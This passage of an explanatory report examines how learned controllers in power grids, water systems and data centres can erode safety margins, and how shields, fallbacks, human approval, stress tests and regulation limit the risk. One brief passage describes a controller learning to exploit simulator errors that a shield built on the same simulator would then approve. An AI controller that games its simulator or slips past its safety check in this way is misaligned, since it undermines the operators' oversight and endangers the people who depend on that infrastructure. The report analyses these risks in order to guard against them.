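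Murray blames years of underinvestment and says that managers, to save money, used reserve pilots before paying volunteers overtime. Southwest's chief executive had acknowledged in November that the airline's growth "got ahead of the tools that we have", but he later insisted that the storm, not technology, caused the collapse. The storm alone is a poor explanation, because other airlines with the same crew software had no similar trouble during it. Southwest's crew scheduling had also failed in much the same way in October 2021, when the airline canceled more than 2,200 flights after thunderstorms in Florida.

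This case comes closest to a failure made worse by optimization. The aircraft program optimized its own part of the schedule but left out a constraint that mattered to the whole airline. A learned controller that left out the same constraint would probably make the same error faster.

### What investigated failures can show

Investigators mostly study failures that have already become large, which makes automatic control look worse than it is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 faults would become large failures without automatic protection. If protection contains 990 of the faults and spreads the other ten, it reduces the number of large failures from 50 to ten. But investigators who study only those ten will find that automation spread the failure every time.

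The three cases can therefore show how failures spread and which changes might have stopped them, especially when investigators simulate the event, as the Iberian panel did, but not how often automation helps. Records of near misses would help researchers estimate that. NERC reviewed the 2024 data-center disconnections in Virginia even though they caused no blackout, and the Iberian panel recommended routine checks after every unexpected generator trip.

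None of these three cases involved a learned controller, but that is also only weak evidence that such controllers are safe. If learned controllers ran 1 percent of infrastructure and were as safe as other controllers, there would be a 97 percent chance that three large failures picked at random involved none of them. If they were ten times as likely to cause a large failure, the chance would still be 75 percent. The three cases also can't establish whether an official investigation has blamed a learned controller for a failure elsewhere.

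Even a thorough investigation might miss a machine-learning system's role in a failure. According to pv magazine, several power plant owners in Spain had no fault records to give the panel, and the panel could not explain some of the disconnections because data were missing. If a machine-learning forecast had led operators to hold too little reserve, investigators might report a forecast error or a reserve shortage without mentioning machine learning. To identify the system's role, they would need to know which version of the software was running, what data it received, what it recommended and whether anyone overrode it.

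## Spare capacity, islands and local backup

Some protections against large failures are physical and do not depend on a controller making good decisions. Spare capacity and boundaries between grids can stop a failure from spreading, and backup supplies limit the harm once a blackout begins. All of them cost money on ordinary days. German grid operators plan to replace part of their spare capacity with automatic action after a fault. Simulations suggest this could save a lot, but much of the saving disappears if operators must also prepare for that action to fail.

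### Preventive and corrective operation

German operators meet the N-1 rule largely through *redispatch*. They pay power plants on one side of a bottleneck to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. Redispatch came to 30.3 terawatt-hours in 2024 and cost €2.9 billion (Lindner, *Curative N-1 Security Restoration of Transmission Systems*, 2026). Operators also need plants on standby for redispatch. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, set this reserve at 7,407 MW for the winter of 2026/27, up from 6,493 MW a year earlier (*Electricity grid reserve capacity requirements confirmed*, 2026).

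Most redispatch is *preventive*, meaning that operators pay for it whether or not a line fails. In *corrective* operation, which German engineers call "curative", they load the lines more heavily and act only after a fault. This is possible because a power line takes several minutes to overheat, so it can temporarily carry more than its permanent limit. Software calculates a response to each listed fault in advance, and the control system triggers that response automatically if the fault happens. Fraunhofer IEE's *Research Project kurSyV* calls this "a fundamental change in the way electricity grids are operated".

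The city with three 100 MW lines draws 240 MW. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from the distant station or $50 from the local plant. Suppose each line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, and the city has a 40 MW battery.

| | Preventive | Corrective |
|---|---|---|
| Imported power before the fault | 200 MW | 240 MW |
| Local generation before the fault | 40 MW | 0 |
| Load on each of the three lines | 67 MW | 80 MW |
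| Load on each surviving line after one trips | 100 MW | 120 MW |
| Load on each surviving line after the battery starts | No battery needed | 100 MW |
| Cost of power per hour | $6,000 | $4,800 |

Corrective operation saves $1,200 an hour, or $10.5 million a year if demand stays at 240 MW, before the cost of the battery. It also meets the N-1 rule, because no line exceeds a limit that applies at the time. The rule therefore doesn't stop an optimizer from replacing spare capacity with software.

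A battery that suddenly adds power in one place would leave the grid with a surplus. A TenneT pilot project avoids this by triggering two 100 MW batteries at the same moment to keep the grid's frequency steady, according to FAU's *EEI Kolloquium 2022* (2022). Conventional measures then take over. A larger battery at Kupferzell in southern Germany can supply 250 MW for an hour. stadt+werk's *Airbag für das Stromnetz* reports that it lets operators load existing lines more heavily and build fewer new ones. Netzentwicklungsplan's *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell* gives 2026 as the planned starting date.

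### If the automatic action fails

Suppose the battery doesn't start. The two surviving lines stay at 120 MW each until one overheats, and the cascade then blacks out the whole city, as in the original example. Under preventive operation, the same fault would not have affected customers.

If a line fails once a year and the battery fails to start one time in 50, this blackout happens about once in 50 years. Corrective operation saves about $525 million in that time, again before the cost of the battery. A five-hour blackout loses 1,200 megawatt-hours, so the saving is larger than the harm unless each lost megawatt-hour does more than about $438,000 of damage. Corrective operation therefore looks worthwhile for a single city, but less so if a hundred cities use the same software, because one error could disable all their batteries during the same storm.

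A second automatic action can back up the first. If the second also fails one time in 50, independently of the first, both fail about once in 2,500 years. But if one in ten failures of the first has a cause that also disables the second, both fail about once in 420 years.

Sous, Kollenda and Moser (2022), in *Untersuchung des Einflusses einer Redundanzanforderung für kurative Maßnahmen*, estimated how much such a backup would add to preventive redispatch in Germany. They simulated every hour of a year in a 2030 scenario and let lines briefly carry 120 percent of their permanent limit after a fault. The most effective corrective action was to cut offshore wind power and replace it with power from pumped-storage plants, which reduced preventive redispatch to 55 percent of its usual volume. When every corrective action needed a backup that used a different technology, the best combination reduced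 it only to 85.9 percent, so more than two-thirds of the reduction was lost.

Using different technologies makes shared design errors less likely, but it limits each pair to what the weaker technology can do. Sous and colleagues expect that pairing actions case by case might recover some of the saving.

A second fault can also happen before operators have restored the margin. European rules require them to return to N-1 security "as soon as possible" but set no deadline. Lindner compared four policies on a small test grid over one simulated day:

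| Policy | Preventive redispatch |
|---|---|
| Preventive N-1 | 16.7 GWh |
| Corrective N-1 | 11.3 GWh |
| Corrective, with a plan to restore N-1 security within two hours | 15.8 GWh |
| Preventive protection against any two simultaneous line failures | 23.7 GWh |

Compared with ordinary preventive operation, corrective operation cut redispatch by 32 percent, but the cut was only 5 percent when the software also had to plan for the return to N-1 security. Corrective operation with this planning is still attractive because it prepares for a second fault, which preventive operation does not. Operators can therefore use the same automation to save money or to make the grid safer, but using more capacity for one leaves less for the other.

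The third policy took 7.3 hours to calculate, too slow for a control room, while the first took 83 seconds. Faster software, whether learned or conventional, could make the third policy practical. Lindner advises operators not to adopt corrective actions until they have studied how to restore N-1 security afterwards.

### The record of special protection schemes

Grid operators have used automatic corrective actions for decades. A *special protection scheme* detects a particular dangerous condition and goes beyond the usual step of disconnecting the faulty part, for example by shutting down a generator or cutting off some customers. An IEEE task force (Vaiman, Hines and colleagues, 2013) counted more than 190 such schemes in western North America. About 62 percent protected a local area, 31 percent protected a wide area, and the remaining 7 percent were safety nets against extreme events.

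In September 2011, two of these schemes contributed to a blackout that affected 2.7 million customers in the southwestern United States and Mexico. One protected a transformer on what was once the only connection between two utilities, and nobody updated the scheme after the utilities built a second connection. The other was meant to separate overloaded lines near the San Onofre nuclear plant. It cut off San Diego's last outside supply, and the plant's generators unexpectedly shut down as well. Both schemes worked as designed, so this was a kind of distribution shift without any machine learning.

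Coordination gets harder as the number of schemes grows. A set of 190 schemes contains almost 18,000 pairs, and engineers have to work out which pairs could affect each other, although most are too far apart to do so. Texas requires a study showing that the failure of any single component of a scheme would not cause cascading outages, which is in effect an N-1 rule for the protection itself.

The successes that Vaiman and colleagues describe came mostly from automatic load shedding, a simpler measure. In Britain in 2008, two large generators failed within two minutes, which was already more than planners had considered credible, and then others failed. Load shedding cut off 1.5 percent of demand, which stopped the fall in frequency, and customers had power again within 20 to 40 minutes.

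Load shedding worked in a case nobody had planned for because it responds to a shortage of power whatever the cause. A scheme built for one transformer works only while the grid around it stays the same. These cases are too few to show how often either approach succeeds, and in Spain load shedding made the high voltage worse.

### What spare capacity protects against

Spare capacity also protects against overloads even when planners never considered their cause. A line with 40 MW to spare can take on another 40 MW after a storm, a faulty relay or an operator's mistake. Spare capacity offers little protection against failures that aren't caused by overloads, and the lightly loaded Spanish lines raised the voltage.

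Newman, Carreras and colleagues used the OPA blackout model in 2004 to test how much margin is worth having. In their baseline, lines became likely to fail only when their load reached a hard limit, and engineers strengthened them only at that point. When the risk of failure and the strengthening both began at 80 percent of the limit, the largest blackouts became up to five times rarer. Starting even earlier brought much less improvement, so they suggest a working margin of 20 to 30 percent. Strengthening lines every day before they failed worked about as well as strengthening them after failures.

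Lines that run reliably up to their hard limit give engineers no early failures to respond to, and in the model they led to more very large blackouts. This agrees with the experiment on small overloads, although lowering the chance that an overloaded line trips had the opposite effect.

Planned margin can also disappear between the schedule and real time. *Abschluss Workshop zu Phase 1 des Branchenprozesses „Herausforderungen Systembetrieb 2030“* (2026), from the German energy ministry (BMWE) and the country's four transmission operators (4ÜNB), describes a study for the operators that simulated each hour of 2030 with 50 possible errors in the renewable forecast two hours ahead. The simulated batteries, with a total capacity of 40 gigawatts, reacted in ways that worsened bottlenecks. Only about 900 of the year's 8,760 hours were free of possible N-1 overloads, and after a single failure a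 line could reach 190 percent of its limit.

These cases are deliberately pessimistic, and the study doesn't estimate their probability. The operators also used them to argue for changes in the power market. But a load of 190 percent is far above the 120 percent that Sous and colleagues allowed after a fault, so their kind of corrective action would probably come too late.

### How large a connected grid should be

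Connecting grids lets each region draw on its neighbors' spare power plants, but it also lets cascades spread farther. In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) used OPA to compare one connected grid with several separate grids that had the same total number of nodes.

The connected grid had fewer blackouts, and the average blackout cut off about the same share of total demand. But as the connected grid grew, its blackout sizes developed a power-law tail, while those of the separate 100-node grids fell off roughly exponentially. The risk comparison assumes that the cost of a blackout rises with the square of its size, so a blackout covering sixteen equal regions costs 256 times as much as one covering a single region.

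| Chance that an overloaded line trips | Best grid size |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 nodes |
| 3.7% | 332 nodes |
| 1.8% | 656 nodes |
| 0.9% | 1,895 nodes |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. These sizes also don't correspond directly to the sizes of real grids, because researchers have modeled the same western North American grid with as few as 1,553 nodes and as many as 19,402.

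The conclusion depends heavily on treating a blackout's cost as proportional to the square of the power lost. If cost were proportional to the power lost, the connected grid would do better, because it had fewer blackouts of about the same average size. The square comes from assuming that larger blackouts last proportionally longer, which the North American records did not confirm. The simulation is good evidence that large connected grids have heavier tails, but much weaker evidence for breaking them up.

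The table also suggests another way to lose some of a safety gain. If better control makes overloaded lines less likely to trip, it becomes worthwhile for operators to connect more regions, but doing so reverses some of the improvement.

### How many links to build

Carreras and colleagues suggest a compromise in which tightly connected regions have only weak links to one another. In *Suppressing Cascades of Load in Interdependent Networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012) studied how many such links would be best, using a sandpile model on two networks. Each node can hold a limited load. A node that reaches its limit sheds one unit to every neighbor, which may push those neighbors to their limits too.

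A few links between the networks made the largest cascades rarer, because some of the excess load moved to the other network. With more links, each network had more cascades that began in the other. Each link also raised the capacity of the nodes it joined, so the whole system held more load for a cascade to release. In one pair of random networks, the risk of a cascade covering more than half of a network was lowest when about 7.5 percent of nodes had a link to the other network.

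That percentage is not a target for real grids, because load in the model moves only to neighboring nodes, whereas a failure in a real grid can overload a line far away. In the model, the best number of links may also differ between two networks with different capacities, so neighboring grid owners might not agree on a number even if they could calculate it.

### Direct-current links and planned islands

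The type of link matters as well as the number. When an alternating-current line trips, its power shifts automatically onto other lines, which is how overloads spread. A direct-current link has converters at both ends that set how much power it carries, so it doesn't pick up extra load after a distant fault. The grids on either side also don't have to be synchronized. Two regions can therefore trade power without most cascades spreading from one to the other.

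The converters are expensive, and the link helps in an emergency only if someone has programmed it to do so. A link left on a fixed setting may keep exporting power from a grid that has run short. Small links also limit how much power a grid can import. Texas has only small direct-current ties to neighboring grids, which could have replaced only a small fraction of the 34,000 MW missing in February 2021.

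A grid can also stay connected normally and split during an emergency into islands that each have to balance their own supply and demand. Suppose a region uses 5,000 MW, generates 4,500 MW and imports the rest. If protection equipment cuts the grid at the region's border, the region has to shed 500 MW of demand, less whatever its reserves can quickly supply. If the grid instead splits along a boundary where 2,000 MW was flowing, the importing side is short by 2,000 MW and may collapse before load shedding can restore the balance. Planners therefore look for boundaries that carry little power and leave enough controllable generation on each side.

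The best place to draw an island's boundary changes from hour to hour with power flows, so software that chooses it in real time could do better than a fixed plan. But a mistaken separation can cause a blackout, as it did in San Diego.

Grids have recovered quickly from some unplanned splits and collapsed after others. In November 2006 the European grid broke into three areas after a line tripped in Germany. Operators shed demand in the two areas that were short of power, and the frequency there returned to normal within 20 minutes. In India in 2012, lines kept tripping after the system split, and all three affected grids collapsed. Vaiman and colleagues report that this cut off nearly 700 million customers.

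Splitting a grid into islands can stop a cascade whose cause nobody foresaw, which is a major advantage over a protection scheme designed for one anticipated fault. The split still has to happen before the failure crosses the island's boundary, and each island needs enough generation and voltage control to operate on its own.

### Local backup or stronger lines

Batteries and generators near customers can keep hospitals, pumps and homes supplied during a blackout, though they don't prevent one on the wider grid. Nesti and colleagues argue that local backup may be a better use of money than strengthening the network, which makes large blackouts only modestly rarer in their city-size model.

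Their second argument is that very long blackouts make up a much smaller share of all blackouts than very large ones do, so a fixed number of hours of backup covers most outages. Many factories also lose a great deal in even a short interruption, so the first hours of backup are worth the most.

If outage durations follow an exponential distribution with an average of three hours, a battery that can supply a building for four hours covers 74 percent of outages completely and cuts total time without power by the same percentage. But it does little in the longest outages, and would have covered about 4 percent of the four days that some Texans spent without electricity in 2021.

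The case for network upgrades is that they prevent blackouts for everyone, including people who can't afford a battery, and let cheaper power reach customers every day. They also look more effective in OPA, where doubling every line made large blackouts almost 30 percent rarer. Tripling the lines brought hardly any further benefit, but adding a 20 percent margin helped much more than doubling them.

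The margin that upgrades add can also erode, as Newman and colleagues point out, and two parallel lines that both run full may leave the grid more vulnerable than it was before the upgrade. The German operators say that new lines alone can't solve their bottlenecks, because wind farms, solar farms and batteries are growing about as fast as the network. Amprion (2022), one of the four operators, presents corrective operation as a supplement to new lines.

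How much an upgrade reduces very large blackouts depends on which theory of the heavy tail is right. The value of local backup depends much less on that, because a hospital's generator helps whether the blackout began with a cascade, a hurricane or a software error. This makes backup for essential services the safer investment against hazards that planners have missed. Backup for every customer is harder to justify, since each battery protects only the building or neighborhood it serves.

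Optimization can erode this protection too. A controller that trades a battery's power for profit may empty it in the evening, when prices are high, just before an outage. As with water tanks, the owner can set a minimum charge for emergencies, but then gives up part of the trading income. Backup systems can also endanger the grid if many sites switch to them at once, as Virginia's data centers did.

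### Restoring power

The total energy that customers lose depends on how long a blackout lasts as well as how large it is. If operators restore every customer in half the time, they halve that loss, whatever caused the blackout.

Most large power plants need electricity to start. After a complete blackout, operators begin with plants that can start on their own, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use them to energize a few lines and start other plants. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because a sudden mismatch between supply and demand could shut down the restored part of the grid. Keeping plants ready for such a *black start*, training staff, and maintaining backup power for control rooms and communications all cost money every year.

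Automatic equipment can interfere with grid recovery. During the European grid split of 2006, wind farms in the area with too much power reconnected automatically and pushed the frequency up further, which delayed its return to normal. Operators need to be able to stop such equipment from reconnecting until the grid is ready.

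## Limits on what a learned controller may do

Besides adding physical protections, engineers can restrict the software itself by checking each action before it takes effect, keeping a simpler controller ready to take over, or having people approve decisions. These restrictions catch many ordinary mistakes but are weaker against errors in the model used for the checks and against dangers that build up over many steps. They also don't prevent margin erosion. None of the laws and guidance covered here explicitly requires evidence about rare, very large failures.

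### How a shield works

A shield sits between the controller and the equipment and checks every action in the same way:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as importing 240 MW over the city's three lines.
2. A simulator or formula predicts the result, in this case 80 MW on each line.
3. The shield compares the prediction with fixed limits.
4. If the prediction is within the limits, the action passes. If not, the shield changes it to a similar action that does pass, or replaces it with a standard one, such as doing nothing.

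A shield whose only limit is 100 MW per line would accept this proposal, even though one tree falling on a line would then black out the city. A shield that also enforced the N-1 rule would replace 40 MW of the imports with local power. Both shields enforce their limits correctly, so the protection depends on which limits the engineers chose.

### A shield tested on simulated grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op, the simulator used for the power-network contests. He trained controllers on a 14-node grid with PPO, the standard method. Some had a single layer that chose actions directly, while others were hierarchical, with an upper layer that proposed a general change to the grid's connections and a lower layer that checked that change and carried it out.

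The shield simulated one step ahead and vetoed any action that would load a line above 98 percent of its limit. After a veto, the controller did nothing for that step. Elsewhere, the paper describes a shield that picks the closest safe action instead. Runs lasted up to 200 steps, or about 17 hours at Grid2Op's usual five minutes per step. In the stress test, Malik disconnected a line in each run.

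| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Random actions, with shield | 102 | 96% | Not given |
| Normal | Single layer, no shield | 164 | 92% | None |
| Normal | Single layer, with shield | 188 | 89% | Not given |
| Line outage | Single layer, no shield | 50 | 121% | None |
| Line outage | Single layer, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
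| Line outage | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

After an outage, the single-layer controller lasted three times as long with the shield as without it. Malik describes the limits as guaranteed however poor the controller is, but peak loading with the shield still averaged 114 percent of the limit. This is probably because the outage itself overloaded a line and doing nothing left it overloaded. A shield that blocks harmful actions can't correct an overload if no available action would.

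The hierarchical controller survived every stress test, but the shield stepped in only about once in four runs. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the controller or from the restricted set of actions it could choose. Malik reports no outage test of the hierarchical controller without a shield, and none in which the controller did nothing. The shield would also rarely step in if the controller hardly ever acted.

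Malik then moved the controllers to a larger grid without retraining them. Every version survived all 200 steps. The hierarchical controller's peak loading was 98 percent without a shield and 87 percent with one, but the single-layer controller reached only 88 percent without a shield. Malik reports no outage test on this grid. He also describes the grid as having 118 nodes in one place and 59 lines in another, although connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines.

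The experiment offers encouraging evidence that a shield can move to an unfamiliar grid more easily than a learned rule can, because engineers can give the shield's simulator the new layout. It is weak evidence about rare failures, since even 20 runs without a failure are compatible with failure in up to 14 percent of similar runs.

### What a shield misses

A shield can approve an unsafe action when its model of the grid is wrong. Suppose a tree has grown under one of the city's lines, so that the line fails at 90 MW instead of 100. The model still uses 100 MW, so the shield approves imports of 200 MW. When another line trips, the remaining two carry 100 MW each, and the weak one fails too. In Spain, a shield that checked only for overloads would have allowed the lightly loaded lines that pushed the voltage up.

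A shield that uses the training simulator has another weakness. If the controller has learned to exploit an error in that simulator, the shield will repeat the error and approve the resulting action. A shield that uses a separately built model is more likely to reject it.

Engineers can compensate for errors of a known size by tightening the limits. If predicted flows may be 5 MW too low, the shield should allow only 95 MW per line after a fault. The city can then import 190 MW instead of 200, which costs another $300 an hour. Tightening the limits this way does not account for kinds of failure that the model leaves out.

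A shield that looks only one step ahead can also miss a danger several steps away. Suppose a water utility must keep 4,800 cubic meters in its tanks. Its pumps supply at most 500 cubic meters an hour, and the town is about to use 700 an hour for four hours. The tanks will lose 200 an hour even at full pumping, so they need to start with 5,600. A shield that looks one hour ahead requires only 5,000, so it lets the controller save electricity by pumping less before the peak. If the tanks start with 5,000, they will be down to 4,800 after the first hour, and even full pumping can't keep them from falling below the reserve.

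Checking every possible sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical. The 2020 contest had 70,000 switching actions, which make 4.9 billion two-step sequences. A check that needs less computation allows an action only if a simple backup controller could keep the system within its limits for the next several hours, starting from the state the action produces. This takes one simulated run per proposed action. It also blocks some safe actions, because a better controller might have kept the system within its limits where the backup could not.

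Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop too slowly for a one-step check to catch, and that a real grid would need a fast, reliable approximate model. If engineers used a neural network as that model, the shield could have the same rare, large errors that Venzke and colleagues found in networks imitating optimal power flow.

### Google's cooling controller

Google's data centers provide an early example of a learned controller with several such restrictions. In 2016 Google and its sister company DeepMind reported that a learned system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. That system only made recommendations, and operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling directly.

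Every five minutes, the successor takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions with low-confidence predictions. It then checks its choice against limits the operators have set, and the local control system checks the instructions again before carrying them out. If the learned system fails or breaks a limit, conventional rules take over. Operators can also switch it off at any time.

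The saving was about 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later. Google had deliberately set narrower limits than the equipment required, and Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some of the possible saving.

Similar controllers have since spread to other buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two commercial sites. Gao co-founded Phaidra, which sells such controllers to industry. In 2024 Meta reported that a controller trained in a simulator had cut supply-fan energy use in its data centers by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent.

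These average savings don't show how often the controllers made a serious mistake or how well the fallback worked in an emergency. Cooling also tolerates mistakes better than a power grid does, because a building usually takes minutes to overheat and a bad decision affects only one site.

### Falling back to a simpler controller

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment. The guidance recommends mechanisms that return control to conventional automation or to people. It also advises operators to set thresholds in advance for switching away from AI, for example when its outputs fall below a performance or safety standard.

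A fallback works only if it can handle the conditions when it takes over. A learned controller may load the city's lines more heavily because it can start the battery after a fault. If the fallback can't start the battery, it lacks the margin it needs, however reliable it is.

The same problem can arise when people take over, as Southwest's crew schedulers found. Operators therefore have to test the fallback at the load and pace of an emergency. Many sites with the same fallback threshold may also switch at once unless engineers stagger the settings.

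### When people have time to approve

CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a source of recommendations that help staff decide faster.

Whether approval is practical depends on the time available. Suppose the time an operator takes to review a proposed action follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two minutes.

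| Situation | Time available | Chance of approval in time |
|---|---|---|
| Between stages of a typical cascade | 15 minutes | 99.9% |
| Between the first reductions in output and the disconnections near Badajoz | 76 seconds | 47% |
| From those disconnections to the total blackout in Spain and Portugal | 13 seconds | 10% |

NERC has seen large loads disconnect and oscillations develop within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. These events are too fast for people to approve each action, but people can approve the controller's rule beforehand. Approving actions one by one suits daily schedules, maintenance plans and the slower stages of a cascade.

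A person with enough time may still approve a bad action. Suppose a warning system checks the grid every five minutes and is right 99 percent of the time, and real danger arises once in 10,000 checks. The system will produce about 100 false warnings for every real one, with nearly three false warnings a day and one real danger every 35 days. Staff may learn to dismiss the warnings. For this reason, CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the rate of real events, and warns that alarm errors can distract staff and lead to further mistakes.

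Staff can also lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. CISA and its partners describe this as a risk but don't measure how quickly it happens. They recommend training people to check AI outputs against other instruments, such as separate voltage readings. Regular practice with the learned controller switched off should slow the loss, but it takes staff time and gives up some of the controller's savings.

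### Gradual rollout and stress tests

Operators usually introduce new software in stages. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then running more realistic trials with real control hardware in the loop, before using the software in live operation. National Grid ESO's shadow mode and Alibaba's pilot on 10 percent of imported products were later stages in this kind of rollout.

A gradual rollout limits the damage from common errors, because engineers can find them while the software controls little. It can also provide evidence faster than a single site could. In less than four months, 100 sites can accumulate the 30 failure-free years needed to show that failures happen no more than once a decade. This calculation assumes that the sites fail independently, and a summer trial includes no winter storms, however many sites take part.

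Small trials also miss dangers that appear only when many people use the same software, such as price swings caused by home batteries. Engineers would have to simulate full adoption before the rollout reaches it.

Stress tests can cover conditions that a trial is unlikely to meet. They are most informative when engineers test the controller on a whole class of hazards that they left out of training, such as stuck sensors or two lines failing together. A grid with 59 lines has 1,711 pairs of lines, so testers can simulate every double outage. A fast simulator can also cover all 32,509 sets of three, but if testers add sensor faults, delays and weather, there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

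The hidden hazards are a fair test only while they stay hidden, because once engineers have adjusted a controller to pass, the test measures how well it handles hazards it was designed for. An outside body could keep a changing set of hazards and reveal them only after each test. A sensible standard would require the controller to lose no more than its fallback would in the same emergency, starting from the same margin. Testers should report the largest losses as well as the average, since training with a risk-averse objective does not show how the controller behaves under unfamiliar faults.

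Even this can't cover hazards nobody has imagined. But it does show whether a controller fails gradually or suddenly in conditions it wasn't trained for, which is useful information about hazards not on the list.

### A rule against margin erosion

A shield that enforces today's limits doesn't stop an operator from changing them next year if the controller performs well. Preventing this requires a rule that bars the operator from counting the controller's gains as spare capacity until engineers have tested the system with the controller switched off.

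Suppose the city's learned controller can start all 40 MW of the battery after a fault, while a simple relay can start only 20 MW. Each line can carry 120 MW for 15 minutes, as in the German example.

| How the operator sets the import limit | Imports | Local generation | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for the battery | 200 MW | 40 MW | $6,000 |
| Credit for what works with the controller off | 220 MW | 20 MW | $5,400 |
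| Full credit for the controller | 240 MW | 0 | $4,800 |

Under the rule, the operator may import 220 MW. If a line trips while the controller is off, the other two carry 110 MW each until the relay starts half the battery and brings them down to 100 MW. The city keeps half of the possible saving and gives up the other half, which is $600 an hour, or about $5.3 million a year. In return, a software failure during a fault no longer causes a blackout. The rule also gives the operator a reason to improve the fallback, because installing a relay that starts the whole battery would let it keep the full saving.

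In slower systems, a learned controller may reduce the safety margin only if people can restore it in time when the controller fails. The British model's lower reserve is reasonable if staff would have enough warning of a failure to start replacement plants before the reserve is needed. A water utility could likewise let its tanks fall lower only after showing that repair crews can restart the pumps before the remaining water runs out.

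Engineers would run most of these tests in a simulator and confirm the results on the real system when demand is low, because switching off a controller on a heavily loaded grid could cause the blackout they want to prevent. They would also have to repeat the tests as demand grows, because a limit that passed five years ago may fail today.

The rule follows from the OPA results but has not been tested in a comparable way. Researchers could add it to OPA by requiring upgrades whenever the simulated grid would fail with the measure switched off, then checking whether large blackouts still become more common. The rule would protect only against the hazards included in the test, so it would not replace general spare capacity.

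### Laws and guidance

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding requirements. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and design for accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

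The Act comes closest to requiring evidence about rare failures. Providers must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks and test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set beforehand. A provider could set a threshold for the probability of a very large outage, but the Act doesn't require this, and an average error rate might be enough to comply. Providers must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but these reports would provide evidence only after a failure.

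Some learned controllers may fall outside these duties. One of the Act's recitals describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity might not fit that description, even though it can use up the margin that protects customers.

Recent action on grid reliability in North America mostly concerns AI as a source of demand. NERC's May 2026 alert and the November filing that Patel describes cover data centers and similar loads, not learned software that runs the grid. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) describes a plan to check security standards against new risks, including AI, but it focuses on cyber and physical security. An operator that uses AI must still meet the general reliability standards, which require it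 to prepare for the same listed faults as any other operator. The OPA simulations suggest that meeting such a list can leave the largest cascades almost as common as before.

The agencies' 2025 guidance is voluntary. It warns of a higher risk of cascading failure when AI ties actions more tightly together, and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. But in its worked example, an imaginary project to predict generator failures, success means 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and 10 percent better overall equipment effectiveness. None of those measures would reveal an increase in rare, very large failures. CISA also recommends logging AI decisions under a distinct identity, which would help investigators work out later what the software did.

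New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI on September 17, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to list every use of AI and disclose their policies for it, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Utility Dive reports that the regulator's concerns include "functional brittleness". Utilities will also have to report their AI use twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked for a similar review there, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*.

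An inventory is a necessary start, because regulators can't examine software they don't know about. The New York order, as reported, does not require a utility to report how its margin has changed since it installed a system, or what would happen if the system failed during an emergency. The twice-yearly reports would be a convenient place for both.
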